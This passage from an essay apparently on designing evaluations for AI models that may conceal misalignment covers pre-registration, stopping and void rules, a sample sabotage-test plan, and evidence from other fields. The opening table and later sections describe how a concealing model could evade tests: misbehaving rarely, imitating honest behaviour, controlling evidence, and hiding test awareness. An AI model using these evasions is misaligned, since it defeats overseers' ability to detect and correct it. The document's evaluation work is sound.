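| Random inspection | The subject cannot predict the inspection or clear up in time, and inspectors recognise violations | Misbehave very rarely, or in one well-hidden place |
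| Tests in which faking leaves a trace | The subject does not know how an honest subject would perform | Imitate the honest pattern |
| Independent evidence | The subject cannot influence it, and it does not fail for the same reasons as the main test | Learn to control that evidence too |
| Costly signals | The act costs a concealer more than it gains, and a sound subject can afford it | Pay the cost when the prize is large enough |
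| Tests designed for falsification | The evaluator knows roughly what falsification costs | Find a cheaper method |

An evaluator who combines test designs should choose ones that the same model could not defeat together. Replayed conversations and random audits of real use both miss a model that waits for one rare opportunity, so passing both is little evidence that a model isn't doing this. Its internal activity might reveal the intention before the opportunity arises, so examining that activity is the more useful addition, even though it is currently less reliable.

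## Does fixing the interpretation in advance help?

Pre-registration means recording the hypotheses, the analysis and the meaning of each possible result before seeing the data. This can stop the evaluator from reinterpreting a result after seeing it, but it cannot make a weak test informative. If sound subjects pass 98% of the time and concealers 95%, a pass is almost no evidence that a subject is sound, with or without pre-registration.

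Such changes can ruin a good test. The original test catches 90% of unsound subjects and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones. If the evaluator accepts every fail, explains away half of the passes as successful concealment, and reports both as "cause for concern", that verdict falls on 95% of unsound subjects and 52% of sound ones. A reader could be 96% sure that a subject that failed the original test was unsound, but only 65% sure that a subject with this verdict was. An evaluator eager to approve can do similar damage by explaining away fails.

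### What to record

The plan should list the rival explanations, including concealment, in enough detail that they predict different results. The claim that the model is hiding something is too vague to predict any result, but the claim that it sabotages work only when it sees no sign of a test predicts more sabotage in realistic tests than in obvious ones.

The evaluator next estimates the probability of each result under each explanation, using planted cases where possible. Some of these estimates will be guesses, but writing them down lets other people challenge them. Together with the prior, the estimates determine the conclusion for each result, and the plan should include what the evaluator will do in each case.

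The plan also needs a stopping rule. An evaluator who distrusts passes may keep testing until the subject fails. If each run wrongly flags 4% of sound subjects and the runs are independent, ten runs will flag 34% of them at least once. Conversely, a developer may repeat the test until the model passes. If each run detects 90% of unsound models, again independently, 41% of them will pass at least once in five runs.

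Plans for testing AI models need more detail than most, because small choices can change the result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran a simulation of anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other settings, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Her template therefore covers the exact model version, the full prompts, the treatment of refusals, and a history of the pilot tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds the rate of harm the test could detect, and recommends recording all this before anyone decides whether to release the model.

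### When to void a test

Some conditions make a result meaningless whether the model passes or fails. If the model recognises the test too often, for example, the evaluator should set aside either result, since recognition can cause both passes and fails. If Apollo had set a limit on recognition before it tested Claude Opus 4.6, readers would know that it would have set aside a fail as well as a pass.

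The rate in real use is a reasonable baseline for that limit. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62 to 76% of traditional alignment tests. In their simulated conversations, this rate and two other measures of awareness were within 2.6 times the real rates. A rule that voids any test where the rate is more than three times the rate in real use would have kept the simulations and voided the alignment tests. The rule would still miss a model that recognises tests without saying so.

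A void result must not count as a pass, or a model that is concealing something could pass by constantly mentioning tests. The evaluator should return to the prior, keep any existing restrictions, and redesign the test. If unsound models recognise tests more often than sound ones, a void result is slight evidence against the model, and the evaluator can specify in the plan how much weight to give it.

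### A sample plan

Suppose a company tests whether a new model would sabotage safety research. The model will do 500 programming tasks copied from real work, and graders will count the acts of sabotage they confirm. Before the test, the evaluator thinks the model is 70% likely to be sound, 10% likely to be a crude violator and 20% likely to be a concealer. The evaluator expects an average of 0.2 confirmed acts from a sound model (all of them grading mistakes), 5 from a crude violator and 0.5 from a concealer. If the acts occur independently, the probabilities are as follows:

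| Confirmed acts | If sound | If crude violator | If concealer | Chance that the model is sound afterwards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 1% | 61% | 82% | Allow safety research, with monitoring |
| One or two | 18% | 12% | 38% | 59% | Allow only supervised work; run the reserve tasks |
| Three or more | 0.1% | 88% | 1% | 1% | Bar the model from safety research |

The rest of the plan covers what could go wrong.

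| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stopping rule | Run all 500 tasks before anyone reads a result. Run the 500 reserve tasks at most once, and only after one or two confirmed acts. |
| Void if | The model mentions tests more than three times as often as in real use, graders find fewer than 16 of 20 planted acts, or the simulated tools fail in more than 2% of tasks. |
| After a void | Return to 70%, keep the existing restrictions and redesign the test. |
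| Changes to the plan | Date and explain each change. Label any change made after someone has seen results. |
| Expiry | The result lapses if the model receives further training or new tools. |

Filling in the first table is useful even if the company never runs the test. The best possible result raises the probability of soundness only to 82%, and nearly all the remaining doubt concerns concealers. If the company requires 90% before it will reduce monitoring, it knows in advance that it needs a better test.

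The table also exposes unreasonable suspicion. An evaluator who wants to count a clean result against the model has to enter probabilities that imply this, and colleagues can then ask where the probabilities came from.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

The best-known evidence comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by an American government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) showed such a benefit.

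Registration forced researchers to name their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found significant benefits on some other heart-related measure, so without registration nearly half might have reported a success. But around 2000, ordinary heart care was also improving, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute became more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

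Psychology shows a similar contrast. Some journals publish Registered Reports, for which they review the plan and decide whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary articles but in only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. The gap does not measure the effect of the plan alone, because the format also removes the journal's incentive to reject disappointing results, and researchers may choose it for riskier ideas. Evidence that ordinary pre-registration has such a large effect is weaker.

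Researchers often depart from their plans without saying so. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 psychology studies that had earned a journal's badge for pre-registration. Two followed their plans exactly and one disclosed every departure. The other 24 failed to disclose at least some departures, and nine of those disclosed none. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the papers checked had kept to the plan or reported every change.

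Medicine has the same problem despite its stricter rules. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials as they appeared in five leading journals and judged 58 of them misreported. Researchers had left out 354 planned outcomes from these trials and added 357 new ones without disclosing it, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 23 of 101 trials had changed their main outcome and that none of the articles mentioned the change. Not every change is self-serving, since 6 of the 16 whose effect the reviewers could judge favoured a significant result.

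A plan therefore protects readers only if someone compares it with the report. An AI company could name an outside checker when it registers the plan.

### Pre-registered tests of AI models

OpenAI's deployment simulation is an unusually well documented example. Williams and colleagues pre-registered a prediction that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat two alternatives. One was to assume that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model, and the other was to estimate the rates from OpenAI's existing tests. The table shows the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the forecasts were no better. Researchers usually want this to be below 0.05.

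| Version | Against assuming no change | Against existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, with a better simulation but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The first prediction failed in every version, while the result of the second depended on the version. A team without a public record could have reported only the most impressive figure. The late corrections also counted against the team's own method. One replaced a miscopied rate of 74 per 100,000 replies with the correct 267.7. The team says the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because the team had already seen the outcomes.

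A third prediction was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of conversations. An audit of about 700,000 conversations found none. Concluding that the prediction held assumes that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. The evidence for this is that it would have caught one fairly common fault in an earlier model. The assumption may still be wrong, but because it was written down, readers can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

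Other teams have disclosed departures from their plans that readers would otherwise have missed. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out medical information that people need, lists its planned analyses beside the ones it ran. The researchers had planned to exclude empty answers but counted GPT-5.2's as harmful. Under the original rule, their first hypothesis held for five of six models and narrowly failed for GPT-5.2. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that its hypotheses came partly from earlier trials with 50 cases per condition, which makes its successful predictions less impressive.

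An evaluator can also adjust a test until a particular model gives the desired result, and then register the final version. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose fixing the test before the model exists. They asked models to judge, for example, which peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the right answer was none. They tried 11 setups on 20 models. When a setup produced a false finding on one model, they checked it on the next model released, and the false finding disappeared in about 73% of cases. In their pre-registered trial, it disappeared in six of seven cases. The protocol blocks most of this tuning, but it would not protect against a flaw that successive models share.

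Some economists doubt that pre-registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that pre-registration is more necessary when experiments are this cheap and fast, since a researcher can try hundreds of versions and leave no trace. Her argument is persuasive for safety tests, where a company may have billions of dollars at stake. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting standard, would at least show readers whether a public plan existed before anyone built the evaluation.

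### Scoring rival explanations

Richards Heuer, who wrote the study of the Nosenko case, developed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), a method intelligence agencies use to keep rival explanations in view. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. Only the negative ratings count, and the hypothesis whose total is closest to zero ranks as the most likely.

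This scoring rule is risky when the analyst suspects concealment. Suppose innocence fits four facts very well and a fifth very badly (2, 2, 2, 2, −2), while a vague theory of deception is mostly neutral (0, 0, 1, 0, −1). ACH ranks the deception theory higher because the four facts that innocence explained don't count towards the score. A theory compatible with any evidence would never receive a negative rating, so the method can favour a self-sealing belief. Writing down the probability of each result avoids this, because a theory that allows every result cannot give them all a high probability.

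*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half of them, chosen at random, learned the method and used it. Everyone estimated the probability that a man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues. The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers would have been off by 33 points. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

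The ACH group was much better at judging which clues were useful, but this did not make its answers more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied the same analysts' working notes and found that most of the ACH group did not follow the rule about counting only negative evidence, and that 80% of the other group had drawn a similar table without being told to. The experiment therefore compared ACH with a quite similar method.

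A larger experiment also found no benefit. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which graffiti was the work of either a gang member or a street artist. Those who used ACH were no more consistent than those who used no method, and they tended to treat evidence that favoured neither side as support for one. The participants were not professional analysts. Neither experiment asked people to detect a deceiver, and in the first, a "truth serum" guaranteed that the man's answers were true. The results are a reason not to rely on ACH, but they do not show how it performs against concealment.

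Simple arithmetic helped more. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers brought the total reduction to 61%. An evaluator can adjust and average the probabilities in a plan in the same way.

#### Adversarial collaboration

A plan written by one evaluator may still leave out the explanation that a critic finds most likely. In an adversarial collaboration, a method the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, opponents design a test together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. Supporters of two theories of consciousness did this for a study published in 2025, and neutral teams tested the predictions on 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither camp abandoned its theory.

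The Forecasting Research Institute tried a related approach to AI risk. It brought together 11 people worried about an AI catastrophe this century and 11 who were sceptical. After weeks of discussion, the typical estimate of the risk was still 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. The two groups looked for questions that events would settle by 2030, but expected even the best of them to close little of the gap.

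The method should work better on narrower disputes. For example, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's assessment could have missed hidden goals in Claude Opus 4.6. They could have agreed on a set of planted models and on how many the assessment had to find, and METR could have kept the models secret until the test.

### Stated updates and company thresholds

A researcher can also record in advance how future evidence should change a belief. In *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a roughly 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be scheming. He then asked how much that estimate was likely to change before such AIs arrived, and which evidence would change it. He thought much depended on whether the AIs could do complex planning without writing it down.

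This commits him to more than a single probability would. By conservation of expected evidence, his possible later estimates must average 25%, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If, for example, he thought there was a 60% chance that the evidence would lower his estimate to 10%, the remaining 40% of outcomes would have to raise it to 47.5% on average.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a post by a different author, describes a change of this kind after the fact. The author's estimate of the chance of scheming in the first AIs that could speed up alignment research tenfold fell from about 25% to about 15%, partly because the kinds of cheating that training now encourages mostly do not favour schemers. The author adds that the same evidence reveals little about vastly superhuman AI. But the 25% figure is what the author "might have guessed in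 2022", so nobody can check the size of the change against a record from that time.

Companies have made more binding commitments in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied stronger safeguards to specified dangerous capabilities. In May 2025 the company applied the next level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make weapons of mass destruction, although it had not established that the model had done so. An inconclusive result led to more caution, as a good plan would require.

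Shortly before, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against certain attacks by insiders. The change may have been sensible, but when a company revises a requirement just before it takes effect, people have reason to suspect that the company could not meet the original. The policy's versions were dated, so outsiders could at least see what had changed.

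### Obsolete plans and leaked plans

AI changes so quickly that a plan may be out of date before the test begins. The plan can include rules for predictable changes, such as Vaccaro's example of switching to harder questions if a model gets more than 90% right in a pilot. For other changes, the evaluator can amend the plan before looking at the results, as OpenAI's team did in April 2026. If the results are already known, the evaluator can still report a new analysis, but as a hypothesis that needs its own test. A plan that no longer fits the model is a good reason to void the test, provided the evaluator would have voided it whether or not the result was favourable.

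Publishing the plan creates a harder problem, because developers train models on text from the internet. A model trained on the plan might recognise the scenarios. It might also learn that mentioning tests will void the result, and so not mention that it suspects one. Fixing the test before the model exists, as Thomas and colleagues recommend, makes this worse, because it gives the plan time to enter the training data.

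An evaluator can prove that a plan existed before the test while keeping it private until afterwards. Before the test, the evaluator publishes a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters a single character. After the test, the evaluator publishes the plan, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. An outside body should hold a copy in the meantime, since an evaluator could otherwise register several plans and reveal only the most convenient one. Publishing the plan still exposes its scenarios to later models, so the evaluator needs new ones for the next test.
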